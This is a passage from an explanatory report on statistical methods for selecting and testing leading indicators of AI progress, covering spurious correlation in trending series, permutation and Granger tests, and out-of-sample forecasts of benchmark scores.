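White's Reality Check, which Leinweber recommends, tests forecasts instead of indicators. It asks whether the best of many models really beats a benchmark, such as an extrapolation of the target's past trend. The forecaster makes a series of forecasts with the benchmark and with each model and then:

1. Calculates, for every model and date, how much smaller the model's squared error is than the benchmark's, and averages this over the dates.
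2. Takes the highest average among all the models.
3. Draws blocks of consecutive dates at random, with repetition, to make an artificial record of the same length.
4. Calculates each model's average on the artificial record, subtracts its real average so that no model has a true advantage, and takes the highest result.
5. Repeats steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial maxima at least as large as the real one.

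This test is the defence best suited to time series, because its blocks preserve the short-term order of the errors. It also works for any kind of model. But it assumes that the models' advantage over the benchmark behaves the same way throughout the period, and it needs a reasonably long series of forecasts. If a model needs four yearly values before its first forecast, a seven-year record leaves only three errors. The test also covers only the models the forecaster includes, so leaving out the failures makes the winner look better than it is. Including many poor models, on the other hand, makes a good one harder to detect. A later version by Hansen reduces this second problem.

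### The cost of a strict search

All these defences reduce false selections by making selection stricter, which also excludes real indicators. Suppose 40 of the 200 candidates are independent of one another and each has a true correlation of 0.15 with the target. Together they account for 90% of the target's variation. With 20 observations, each has only about a 10% chance of passing a 5% test, so about four pass, along with eight useless candidates. Those four account for only 9% of the variation. A Bonferroni correction would exclude nearly all of the 40.

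Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, study such cases by comparing two kinds of penalised regression. Both add a penalty to the squared error:

$$\text{lasso: } \lambda\sum_j|\beta_j| \qquad\qquad \text{ridge: } \lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2$$

Ridge regression shrinks all the weights but, unlike the lasso, keeps every variable. Shen and Xiu compare both with a forecast that ignores the predictors. They prove that when all the signals are weak, ridge regression beats this forecast for a wide range of $\lambda$, while the lasso at best equals it. Ridge regression can beat it even when most of the candidates are useless, provided that the real ones are weak. They found weak signals in four of their six economic datasets when they used a constant forecast as the baseline, and in all six when they used a model based on economic theory.

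Liao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization*, find that adding random noise variables improves a forecast when there are about as many useful predictors as observations. They assume that a few hidden factors drive both the target and the useful predictors, so that each predictor contains a little of the information. Even if a forecaster identified every useful predictor, an ordinary regression on those alone would forecast badly in this case. In a test on national economic growth, 60 real predictors alone gave a mean squared error of 20.24, and adding noise variables reduced it to about 1.0.

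The noise contains no information about growth, but adding many random columns shrinks the weights on the real predictors, almost as a ridge penalty would. The result is therefore an argument against using regression without shrinkage on a large selected set of predictors, and a weaker argument against using it on a small set. With normally distributed predictors and 30 observations, estimating three weights raises the variance of the forecast error by about 12%, while estimating 20 weights more than triples it.

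*Bad estimation, good prediction* (2025) reports that selecting variables with the lasso can still predict well when many variables matter, because many variables in a large pool are close to combinations of others. A short list also takes less work to measure. But the same paper warns against treating the selected variables as the true ones. An earlier analysis of economic data favoured models with many predictors in five of six applications, and *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020) examines how far that conclusion depends on the assumptions made before seeing the data.

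Shen and Xiu's treatment of mixed signals is probably the most useful idea here for AI forecasting. They fit the strong predictors first and then apply ridge regression to the remaining errors. A forecaster could first fit the target's past trend, perhaps with one or two indicators chosen on theoretical grounds, and then use the other indicators to make small adjustments. The gain may be small, since Shen and Xiu found that their theory describes samples of a few hundred observations well, and AI forecasters have only a few dozen.

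With so little data, including a useless indicator seems a more serious error than leaving out a weak but real one. The useless indicator makes the current forecast worse, while the omission does little harm at first because the weak indicator's weight could not be estimated accurately anyway. The omission can also be reversed later, since each new AI system makes the next test stronger, but only if someone keeps recording the series.

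## Why does almost every indicator seem to track AI progress?

More data make chance correlations rarer, but they do not remove a second source of false selections, which is that nearly all AI series rise over time. Across 757 AI models, capability and release date have a rank correlation of 0.88. An indicator that is just as closely related to the date, but has no other connection with capability, will still correlate with capability at roughly 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77. With 20 observations, that is above even the strict cut-off of 0.73 for a pool of 200 candidates, so an unrelated series that rises over time, such as the number of electric cars on Norwegian roads, would probably pass.

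The statistician Udny Yule described such "nonsense correlations" in 1926. *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (Granger and Newbold, 1974) gave the problem its usual name and showed how badly these correlations mislead regression. Granger and Newbold simulated random walks, series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. A random walk has no tendency to rise, but it can stay far from its starting point for a long time, so two unrelated walks often seem to move together or in opposite directions. In each of 100 runs, they regressed one 50-value walk on one to five others, all independent of it.

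| Unrelated series in the regression | Significant at 5%, levels | Average adjusted $R^2$, levels | Significant at 5%, changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% |

The last column uses the changes from one value to the next, and the test works about as it should on them. Granger and Newbold also cite a regression that used real data, with British consumption regressed on the money stock and another spending series for 1947 to 1962. The adjusted $R^2$ was 0.99 for the levels and −0.03 for the yearly changes.

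The reason is that an observation adds little information if it nearly repeats the one before. Suppose that two unrelated series both have a correlation of $\phi$ between neighbouring values. According to a formula that Granger and Newbold take from Kendall, the variance of the correlation between the two series is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\phi^2}{1-\phi^2}$$

With independent observations, the variance would be about $1/n$. With 20 observations and $\phi = 0.9$, it is 0.48, about the same as with two independent observations.

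The problem is worse for series that rise at every step. If two series of 20 values both do so, their Spearman correlation is exactly 1 and xi is at its maximum of $18/21 = 0.857$, whatever the series measure and however uneven the steps are. Cumulative totals, such as all AI patents granted to date, rise by construction, so they always reach these values when the target has also risen at every step.

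### Why shuffling the data does not help

Measures that detect curved relations can also find correlations between unrelated series. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, simulated 2,000 pairs of unrelated walks at each of seven lengths. The average distance correlation was 0.51 for walks of 50 values and 0.50 for walks of 5,000. For the random steps in these walks, it fell from 0.24 to 0.025. They also prove that the distance correlation between such walks does not shrink to zero as the walks get longer. In any random walk, values far apart in time tend to be far apart in size, so large distances in one series tend to coincide with large distances in the other.

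Spearman's correlation has the same problem. In *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026), 37% of pairs of unrelated random walks, each with 2,000 values, had a Spearman correlation beyond ±0.5. The usual threshold for significance at that length is ±0.044, which gave false positives for about 95% of the pairs.

Permutation tests also fail on random walks. In Zhu and Xie's simulations, the test at the 5% level found a relation in 94% of unrelated pairs of walks with 100 values each and in all 300 pairs with 500 values each. When applied to the random steps instead of the walks, it was wrong about 5% of the time, as intended.

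*Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) explains that a permutation test is exact only if every ordering of the data is equally likely. A rising series fails this condition, because shuffling turns it into noise. For the two rising series of 20 values, only two of the 20! possible orders give a Spearman correlation as far from zero as the real one. The p-value is less than one in a billion billion, but it is evidence only that both series have a trend. Longer series make the test worse, because the average squared distance covariance over the shuffles shrinks relative to the real one as $n$ grows, which makes the real value look more exceptional.

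Xie and Zhu calculate a cut-off for Spearman's correlation that allows for random walks. The correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value, which kept false alarms close to 5% in their simulations. However, this cut-off severely reduces the test's power. They construct two walks in which each step of one is an exact function of the matching step of the other, and in long samples the corrected test detects the relation no more often than it gives false alarms. The cut-off also assumes that neither walk tends to rise. Two unrelated series that rise at every step have a Spearman correlation of 1 and would pass, so the correction is of little use for AI capability.

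### Using changes instead of levels

The traditional remedy is differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous one. For a series that grows by a percentage, such as training compute, the forecaster takes logarithms first so that the differences approximate growth rates. After differencing, two rising series match only if their growth speeds up and slows down together.

As Zhu and Xie point out, differencing changes the question from whether capability is high when the indicator is high to whether capability grows unusually fast in the quarters when the indicator does. A slow influence, such as research funding that raises capability gradually over five years, might leave almost no trace in the quarterly changes. Differencing also magnifies measurement error. AI models appear at irregular intervals, so the forecaster has to divide each change by the time between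 releases, which produces extreme growth rates when two models come out a week apart.

Differencing, which means testing changes instead of levels, can also produce false alarms. When Granger and Newbold added independent noise to their random walks, the test on changes gave false alarms 7% to 13% of the time. The noise in one value enters two successive changes with opposite signs, so neighbouring changes are again correlated. They did not consider differencing a universal cure, and suggested fitting both levels and changes and interpreting the results together. This seems right for AI data. If an indicator is strongly related to AI progress in levels but not in changes, the two may only share a trend, or the indicator's effect may be too slow or the data too noisy for the relation to show up in changes.

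### Removing the release date

Another remedy is to predict the target and the indicator separately from the release date, then use any measure of dependence to compare the two sets of prediction errors. A positive error for the target means that a model is more capable than usual for its date, so the method tests whether such models also have unusually high indicator values for their date. It keeps every observation and works with irregular dates, so it is convenient for data with one row per AI model.

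Two series can stay correlated after a straight-line trend is subtracted from each, if both curve the same way. For example, if you subtract the best-fitting straight line from the squares of the numbers 1 to 20, and do the same for their cubes, the remainders still have a correlation of 0.99 because both series bend upwards. Two AI series that both accelerate would behave the same way. Subtracting a more flexible curve would remove the bend, but with 20 observations, adding flexibility would soon remove nearly all the other variation too.

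If a series is a random walk instead of a trend with noise, subtracting a fitted line removes only part of its wandering. What remains is still strongly correlated from one date to the next, so unrelated indicators still appear to track AI progress too often. *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (Durlauf and Phillips, 1988) studies this mistake, which it calls spurious detrending. Forecasters can rarely tell the two kinds of series apart from a short record, so they would do well to try both differencing and trend removal.

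Many researchers would object that the date doesn't cause anything. Capability rises because developers use more compute, better algorithms and more data, and a method that removes the date removes much of the effect of these causes. A small model shows how serious this can be. Let the indicator $X$ grow by $g$ per period with departures $u$ from its trend, and let it cause the target $Y$:

$$X_t = gt + u_t, \qquad Y_t = bX_t + e_t$$

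If the departures $u$ have a standard deviation of $\sigma_u$ and the independent noise $e$ has one of $\sigma_e$, the correlation that remains after removing the trend is

$$\frac{b\,\sigma_u}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

The correlation no longer depends on the growth rate $g$. With $b = 1$ and $\sigma_e = 1$, it is 0.71 if $\sigma_u$ is 1 but only 0.20 if $\sigma_u$ is 0.2, even though the indicator has the same effect on the target in both cases. A cause that stays close to its trend will therefore look nearly useless as a predictor.

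The objection is correct about causes but matters less for forecasts, because the target's own trend already includes the effect of steady growth. But if training compute growth slowed sharply after a long steady period, forecasters would need to know the effect, and the steady years would have provided little evidence about it. Compute should therefore stay on the list even if it fails this test, because of what researchers know about scaling.

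Release date accounts for only about half of the variance of the leading factor in benchmark scores, so about half remains to be explained after removing the date. But much of the rest may be the difference between large flagship models and small, cheap ones of the same age. An indicator could predict that difference well and still be little help in predicting next year's best model.

### Shifting a series or moving it in blocks

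A forecaster can change the shuffle, rather than the data, to preserve more of the order in time. One way is to shift a whole series, which *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes as a special case of permutation testing. Each shifted series is as smooth as the original and differs only in its alignment with the other series.

*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) gives a version that guarantees a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$. It compares the real alignment with shifts of up to $N$ steps in either direction and finds a relation if the value at the real alignment is among the top $\alpha(N+1)$. At the 5% level, $N$ must be at least 19, so the shifted series must be 38 values longer than the stretch compared. Five years of monthly data would leave 22 months to compare. The guarantee also halves the power relative to an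 approximate test that is valid when $N$ is large.

The circular-shift test requires one of the two series to be stationary, and levels of AI progress are not. If two series of 20 values both rise throughout, their Spearman correlation is 1. Shifting one of them by one step, with its end wrapped round to the beginning, lowers the correlation to 0.71, and shifting it by ten steps lowers it to −0.50. The real alignment always gives the highest correlation, so any two such series get the lowest possible p-value, 0.05, even if they are unrelated.

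Block permutation cuts a series into blocks of consecutive values and shuffles the blocks. *Change-point detection for multivariate and non-Euclidean data with local dependency* (2019) uses a circular form of it because ordinary shuffling produced too many false alarms when searching for abrupt changes. Shuffling blocks keeps the short-term order within them but breaks up any trend longer than a block, so the forecaster has to remove the trend first. Longer blocks preserve more of the order but leave few possible arrangements. For example, 20 values in blocks of five make four blocks, which can be ordered in only 24 ways.

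*Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) keeps the ordinary shuffle but divides the test statistic by an estimate of its standard deviation that allows for dependence over time. With enough data, the statistic then has the same distribution in shuffled and real data when there is no relation. The method still requires stationary data, and 20 or 30 observations are too few to estimate that standard deviation well.

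### Testing against the target's own past

Granger's test, which Clive Granger proposed in 1969, is a formal check for a leading indicator. The forecaster chooses a number of lags $L$ and fits

$$Y_t = a + \sum_{i=1}^{L} b_i Y_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{L} c_j X_{t-j} + e_t$$

The forecaster then fits the equation again without the $X$ terms. If $S_1$ and $S_0$ are the sums of squared errors with and without them, and $n$ is the number of dates that have all their lags, the test statistic is

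$$F = \frac{(S_0 - S_1)/L}{S_1/(n-2L-1)}$$

A large value is evidence that at least one $c_j$ differs from zero. Statisticians then say that $X$ "Granger-causes" $Y$, a misleading term because the test concerns only prediction.

An indicator can lead AI capability without affecting it if both respond to a third factor at different speeds. New investment might raise chip orders within weeks and model capability a year later, so chip orders would lead capability even if the chips went into products instead of research. Expectations can also make an effect look like a cause. A company that expects its next model to be much better may lease data centres for customers before the release, so the leases would come before the improvement even though the expected improvement prompted them. An indicator's apparent effect depends on which other variables are in the equation, and adding investment could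 make that of chip orders disappear.

Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, applied the test to the shares of AI publications from China, the United States, the European Union and India. Two of the twelve directed pairs were significant at the 5% level. Past American shares helped predict China's ($p = 0.017$), and past European shares helped predict America's ($p = 0.039$). Neither result meets the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.0042. Hung treats the results only as sources of hypotheses. He notes that each series has just 26 yearly values and that shares must add up to 100%, so a gain for one region forces a loss elsewhere and can create a predictive relation by arithmetic alone. The usual critical values of the F-test are also unreliable for series that have not had their trends removed, and China's share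 of AI publications rose from 5% to 36%.

The equation is linear, unlike Yousuf and Feng's screening method, but their way of setting a cut-off for strong indicators could be useful more widely. They generate 1,000 artificial series that are unrelated to the target but have some dependence over time, score each one, and use the 99th percentile of the scores as the cut-off. A forecaster could generate artificial indicators with the growth and persistence of real AI series and check how often they score at least as well as a real candidate. A short record gives only a rough idea of persistence, so it would be wise to try several plausible values.

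### Papers, patents and training compute

In *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis*, Bin Ramli (2026) applied Granger's test to three common sources of AI indicators. He sampled 20,000 research preprints and 10,000 American patents, sorted them into eight topics by textual similarity, and counted the documents in each quarter. The target was the largest training compute of any notable AI model in each quarter from 2016 to 2026, taken from Epoch AI's database. He converted paper counts and compute to differences of logarithms, as is recommended to avoid spurious regression, and used two lags.

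Paper volume did not significantly predict compute growth in any topic. The p-values ran from 0.14 for data engineering to 0.81 for large language models and averaged 0.50, the expected value for indicators with no predictive power. Bin Ramli overstates the result by writing that it "confirms" that paper volume alone does not predict compute growth.

The period contains at most 43 quarters, and about 40 remain after differencing and two lags. If paper volume really explained a tenth of the variation in compute growth that compute's own past doesn't explain, it would be a useful indicator, but the test would have only about a 40% chance of detecting it. If it explained a twentieth, the chance would be a little over 20%.

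The data make detection even harder. If 20,000 papers were spread evenly over eight topics and 43 quarters, each count would include about 58 papers. If the papers were a random sample, sampling alone would give the quarterly growth rates a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points, enough to hide most real changes in research activity. The largest compute in a quarter is also erratic, because it falls whenever a record-breaking model is not followed by an equally large one in the next quarter. The two lags cover only half a year, and new research could easily take longer than that to influence a large training run. The study therefore does not support using paper counts as a leading indicator of compute, but it also provides hardly any evidence against them. It did not test whether paper counts predict capability.

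The same study reports that patents lead papers by 10 to 32 quarters, depending on the topic. An eight-year lead for patents on neural network layers would be surprising, since researchers usually expect papers to come first. Bin Ramli based these estimates on raw quarterly counts rather than growth rates. He shifted one series against the other by up to 40 quarters in each direction and kept the offset with the highest correlation.

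With raw counts, the correlation tends to be highest at the lag that lines up the two series' peaks, and the sampling probably determined where those peaks fell. Paper counts jump in 2026, which Bin Ramli attributes to recent database updates. The patent data stop in 2025, and the most recent filings are probably incomplete because applications take 18 to 36 months to become public. A paper peak in early 2026 and patent peaks between early 2018 and the summer of 2023 would produce the whole range of leads. Patents also lead in all eight topics, which fits a shared flaw in the data better than eight separate histories of invention.

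The longest leads rest on very little data, because at an offset of 32 quarters no more than 11 quarters overlap. Bin Ramli also tried 81 offsets per topic without testing whether the best one was better than chance. He limits the pattern to "this specific streaming sample". Repeating the calculation with complete counts, without 2026 or the incomplete recent filings, and on growth rates instead of levels would show whether any of the lead survives.

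## Which indicators have improved forecasts on unseen data?

An indicator can pass every check described so far and still be useless for forecasting. Its relation with the target may be real but so weak that estimating its weight adds more error than the indicator removes, or the relation may hold for several years and then break down. Forecasters check for these problems with an out-of-sample test, comparing their forecasts with data they didn't use to choose the indicators or fit the model.

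### What makes a test fair

A common mistake in such a test is to choose the indicators on the full dataset and test only the final model. Suppose a forecaster uses 20 observations to pick the best of 200 useless candidates. The chosen indicator's correlation with the target in those observations will typically be about 0.62. The forecaster then leaves out each observation in turn and predicts it from a line fitted to the other 19. Because every left-out observation has already helped to pick the indicator, the average squared error will seem to be about 30% lower than if the forecaster had simply predicted the mean, but on new data it would be almost 40% higher.

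To avoid this, the forecaster has to repeat the whole search each time an observation is left out, using only the remaining observations. The same applies to any other choice that depends on the data, such as how to fill gaps, which lag to use and how strongly to shrink the weights.

Leaving out observations at random is still too generous for forecasts, since AI models released in 2026 would then help to predict one from 2024. A forward test avoids this:

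1. Pick a starting date and hide all later data.
2. Choose the indicators and fit the model using only the data that remain.
3. Forecast the target $h$ months ahead, then reveal the true value and record the error.
4. Move the date forward and start again from step 2.

The forecaster can keep all the earlier data at each step or drop the oldest. Dropping old data helps if relationships change over time, but AI records are usually too short to allow it. Anyone who tries many models needs to correct for repeated searching, for example with White's Reality Check.

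A forecasting test that withholds later data can still include hindsight if the indicator itself was revised afterwards. The best-known example is the American composite leading index, a weighted average of series such as building permits and share prices that officials compiled to give early warning of recessions. They revised the underlying figures, changed the components in light of experience, and recalculated the index for earlier years, so its published history contained a good deal of hindsight. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) forecast industrial production using only the figures available at each date. The index did substantially worse than in tests on revised data.

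The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar problem. Epoch AI estimates all model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, so a benchmark published this year can change the capability estimate for a model from two years ago. A strict test would need copies of the index saved at each past date.

The errors also need a baseline. The simplest one continues the target's average growth so far:

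$$\hat{Y}_{t+h} = Y_t + h\,\bar{g}_t$$

Here $\bar{g}_t$ is the average monthly change up to date $t$. For METR's time horizon, $Y$ would be the logarithm of the horizon. The forecaster then divides the mean squared error of the indicator-based forecasts by the baseline's. A ratio below 1 means the indicators reduced the error.

This ratio is very uncertain with only a few forecasts. An indicator that makes no difference on average has an even chance of improving the forecast at each date, so it has a one in 16 chance of improving the forecasts at all four of four independent dates. That chance falls below 5% only with five dates. Forecast dates are also rarely independent, because two six-month forecasts made a month apart share five months.

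### Forecasting benchmark scores from compute and release date

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) came closest to such a test on AI data in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They took 38 language models with scores on six benchmarks and split them by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. They then tested each forecasting method on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it on all the earlier groups.

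All six of Pimpale and colleagues' methods start from either the release date or the training compute. Two fit an S-shaped curve directly from that input to the benchmark score. The other four first forecast a measure of general capability with a straight line, then convert that forecast into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. This measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, the first principal component of the scores on all benchmarks except the one being predicted. Pimpale and colleagues recalculated PC-1 at each step from earlier models only.

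The table gives the root mean square error for frontier models. A model counts as frontier if no model with an earlier date or less compute had scored higher. An error of 0.1 is ten percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The direct forecast from release date only extends the benchmark's own trend, so it can serve as the baseline. Forecasting from compute instead reduced the error by 5%, which is too small a difference to mean much with so few frontier models. Using release date to predict PC-1, and then PC-1 to predict the benchmark score, reduced the error by a third.

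This does not make PC-1 a leading indicator, though. Let $x$ be the release date and $z$ the value of PC-1. The two steps are

$$z = cx + d, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(ez + f) = \sigma\big(ec\,x + (ed + f)\big)$$

The result is again an S-shaped curve in the release date, the same kind that the direct method fits. The forecaster predicts later scores from the date alone, not from a current value of PC-1. The gain must therefore come from a better estimate of the curve's slope and position. PC-1 averages out some of the noise in the benchmarks it combines, and the second step uses all the models instead of only those at the frontier.

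In the same study, a good fit did not guarantee an accurate forecast. For frontier models, a straight line from either input accounted for at least 91% of the variation in either intermediate measure, which suggested that all four two-step methods would work about equally well. But on unseen models, the method that went from compute through Elo had the largest error of the six methods, more than twice that of the best.

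Pimpale and colleagues also tested how well each measure predicts benchmark scores across all models, not just those at the frontier, when its value for the new model is known. The errors were 0.068 for PC-1, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date. Compute was clearly better than release date here, but in only one of three comparisons in the frontier forecasts. A likely reason is that compute separates large models from small ones of the same age, which is little help in forecasting the best model.

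Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead. The test also used the scores available when the study was done. Where the leaderboard's operators tested an older model long after its release, a forecaster at the time would not have had its score.

### A forecast that came due

For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the path from release date through Elo, which had come second in the test, because they could get the data for it. Developers no longer disclose the training compute of most frontier models, and many models lack some of the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires.

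One target was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an AI agent has to fix. The forecast for January 2026 was 54% with a simple agent and 87% with the best available tools and prompts, though another passage in the paper gives 55% and 85%. The forecasts were far apart because scores at the time depended heavily on the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple agent that Pimpale and colleagues built and 62% with the best public one.

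Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the high forecast was about six points too high. The low forecast was much too low. By the end of 2025, several models using a minimal agent scored above 70% on the benchmark's own leaderboard, more than 15 points above that forecast. The agent differed from the one in the study, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than they forecast because their method ignored the new practice of training models to reason at length before answering.

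It is hard to say how much credit the high forecast deserves, because the benchmark turned out to be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If those tests rejected every solution except the expected one, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push scores up. A forecast can therefore be nearly right about the recorded score but wrong about the underlying ability, or the reverse.

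This forecast also has no published baseline. A simple extension of the benchmark's own trend might have been just as accurate. Even with a baseline, one outcome could not have shown which method was better.

### Predicting one benchmark from the others

PC-1 reduces a model's abilities to one number. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether several numbers would predict better. It used the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, copied from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear more than once. The main targets were four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools. One of them, GDPval, ranks models by pairwise comparisons of their work on professional tasks.

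Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. He divided the configurations into five groups and used each group in turn as the test set. He scaled the scores and ran the factor analysis separately within each training set, so the test configurations did not influence the factors. Factor analysis resembles principal component analysis but uses only the variation that the benchmarks share.

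| Predictors of the hidden benchmark | Error on test configurations | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| First factor only | 0.950 | 11% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% |
| Three factors and model details | 0.438 | 80% |

The errors are in standard deviations of the target, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. Each row uses whichever regression method did best with those predictors.

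With ridge regression, predictions from three factors had a mean squared error 0.037 lower than predictions from the average score (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), a reduction of roughly 16%. The error also fell on the eight non-economic benchmarks, by a mean of 0.048. Other numbers of factors reduced the error too, by 0.021 with two factors and 0.059 with five.

Methods that combine many decision trees gave the opposite result. Using three factors increased the squared error by 0.23 in a random forest and by 0.18 in gradient boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. A forecaster would have preferred ridge regression anyway, because the tree methods were less accurate even with the average score as the only predictor. But the reversal shows that a flexible model can fail to benefit from useful information when it has only 96 observations. With data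 on a few dozen AI models, a penalised linear regression, perhaps with one or two transformed variables, is probably the safer choice, even if the indicators were chosen with a measure that detects curved relationships.

The choice of baseline mattered even more than the choice of regression. If Zhu had compared the three factors with the first factor instead of the average score, the gain would have been about 0.7, nearly twenty times as large, even though both baselines summarise a model in a single number.

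According to the file records, Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and thresholds 59 minutes before collecting the data, and made the plan public only afterwards. Unfortunately, the plan did not specify a regression method, and much depended on that choice.

Zhu assigned configurations to groups without regard to their dates, so newer models helped to predict older ones. The test therefore does not show whether today's factors would predict next year's scores better than today's average does. Two settings of the same model could also end up on opposite sides of the split, but keeping only one row for each of 89 models gave almost the same gain, 0.038, so duplicates do not explain the gain. When predicting one economic benchmark, Zhu also kept the other three among the predictors. Excluding all three would have made the test harder.

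### Choosing questions instead of indicators

None of these studies selected a few indicators from a large pool. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) did so in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, though not to predict AI progress. A full benchmark can be expensive to run, so they looked for a small set of questions that would predict a model's score on the whole benchmark. Each question was a candidate indicator, each AI model was an observation, and the full score was the target.

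They selected questions with mRMR, using mutual information to measure dependence. They divided each question's relevance by its redundancy instead of subtracting, because dividing worked better in their tests. They then predicted the full score with ridge regression, or with a version that also uses products of the scores on pairs of questions. These products can help when getting both questions right is more informative about a model than the two answers taken separately.

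For questions marked right or wrong, Bowyer and colleagues used two leaderboards, one with 448 models and the other with about 80. They chose the questions and fitted the regression on 15, 30 or 50 models, then tested the predictions on the rest, repeating this for five random splits. With 30 or 50 models, mRMR followed by the regression with products had smaller errors than the other methods and ranked the test models more accurately. The questions it chose also varied less between splits.

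With very few models, mutual information could no longer identify the informative questions, and a method that picked questions to represent the whole benchmark had smaller errors. AI forecasters often have samples close to that size. When there is too little data to identify the best indicators, choosing a varied set for coverage may work better than searching for the strongest relations.

Much of the improvement came from the second stage. An older method that grouped similar questions and took a weighted average of representative ones became competitive once Bowyer and colleagues replaced the average with a regression. For questions with graded scores, mRMR was not consistently better than trying 10,000 random sets and keeping the best.

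Screening AI indicators would be considerably harder than choosing benchmark questions that predict the full score. The full score is the average of all the questions, so most questions are related to it by construction, but economic and technical series may be unrelated to the outcome being forecast. The main tests of question selection also used models similar to those used for fitting, whereas a forecaster wants to know about models stronger than any seen so far.

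The predictions tended to be too low for the strongest models and too high for the weakest. For example, if two models answer every selected question correctly, they get the same predicted score even if one is far better on the rest of the benchmark. Bowyer and colleagues therefore advise against using a selected set for models that are much stronger than those used to choose it. When they used weak models to predict the scores of strong ones, a different method worked best: prediction-powered inference, which corrects a model's predictions with a sample of real results.

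### Compute and labour as causes of progress

Economic theory offers another way to avoid a large search. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, explain AI progress with two inputs, the stock of computing capacity $K$ and the number of people $L$ in relevant occupations:

$$Y_t = A_t K_t^{\alpha} L_t^{1-\alpha}$$

$Y$ is a measure of output, such as the number of papers or an index of benchmark results, and $A$ is productivity. Douglas and Verstyuk calculated $\alpha$ from the share of an industry's income that goes to its employees, instead of fitting it to the data. Under standard economic assumptions, this share equals $1-\alpha$. It is about 80% for American research and development organisations, so $\alpha$ is 0.20. They then had to estimate only the average level of $A$ for each output.

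If the number of researchers stays the same, output doubles when $K^{0.2}$ doubles, which requires computing capacity $K$ to grow by a factor of $2^5 = 32$. Capacity doubles about every two years, so this takes about ten years. Papers and patents did double about every ten years.

The model accounted for 93% of the variation in patents, 88% in papers, and 73% in an index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from thousands of machine learning benchmarks. Fixing $\alpha$ in advance protects well against picking a value that fits by luck. But these figures measure the fit to the same years that Douglas and Verstyuk used to estimate $A$. All the series also rise over time, so a straight line through the logarithm of each output might fit just as well.

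The benchmark results also grew much faster than the model implies, doubling every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that this happened because AI research has been taking a growing share of all computing. They note that the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, grew from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. This is plausible, but a forecaster in 2010 would have had to predict the growing share as well. The study gives good reasons to keep compute and the number of researchers among the candidates, but no evidence that they reduce forecast errors.

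### Screening hundreds of economic series

No published study appears to have screened a broad pool of AI indicators with nonparametric measures and then tested the selected ones on later data. The best evidence on the whole procedure comes from economics, where forecasters have decades of monthly data.

Yousuf and Feng tried to predict American employment and personal income six months ahead. They used 132 monthly series from 1984 to 2011, each at four delays, giving 528 candidate predictors. They made 144 forecasts, starting with January 2000, and based each on 178 monthly observations. The baseline was an autoregression, a linear forecast from the target's own changes in the latest four months.

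The table gives mean squared errors relative to that baseline. "Lasso" means a form of the lasso chose individual series. "Averaging" means the forecast used the first four principal components and the target's own past values.

| Method | Employment | Personal income |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso on all candidates | 1.14 | 0.80 |
| Distance correlation, then lasso | 1.15 | 0.71 |
| Partial distance correlation, then lasso | 1.19 | 0.72 |
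| Averaging of all candidates | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Pearson's correlation, then averaging | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Distance correlation, then averaging | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Partial distance correlation, then averaging | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The effect of the indicators depended on the target and on the second stage. Averaging improved both the income and the employment forecasts. Short lists of individual series improved the income forecasts but made the employment forecasts 14% to 19% worse than forecasts made without indicators.

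Screening made less difference than averaging did. Partial distance correlation, which accounts for the target's own past, lowered the relative error from 0.70 to 0.63 for employment and from 0.58 to 0.52 for income. Ordinary distance correlation barely changed the income forecasts and made the employment forecasts worse than using every candidate. So ignoring the target's past seems to have hurt the forecasts more than detecting curved relationships helped them.

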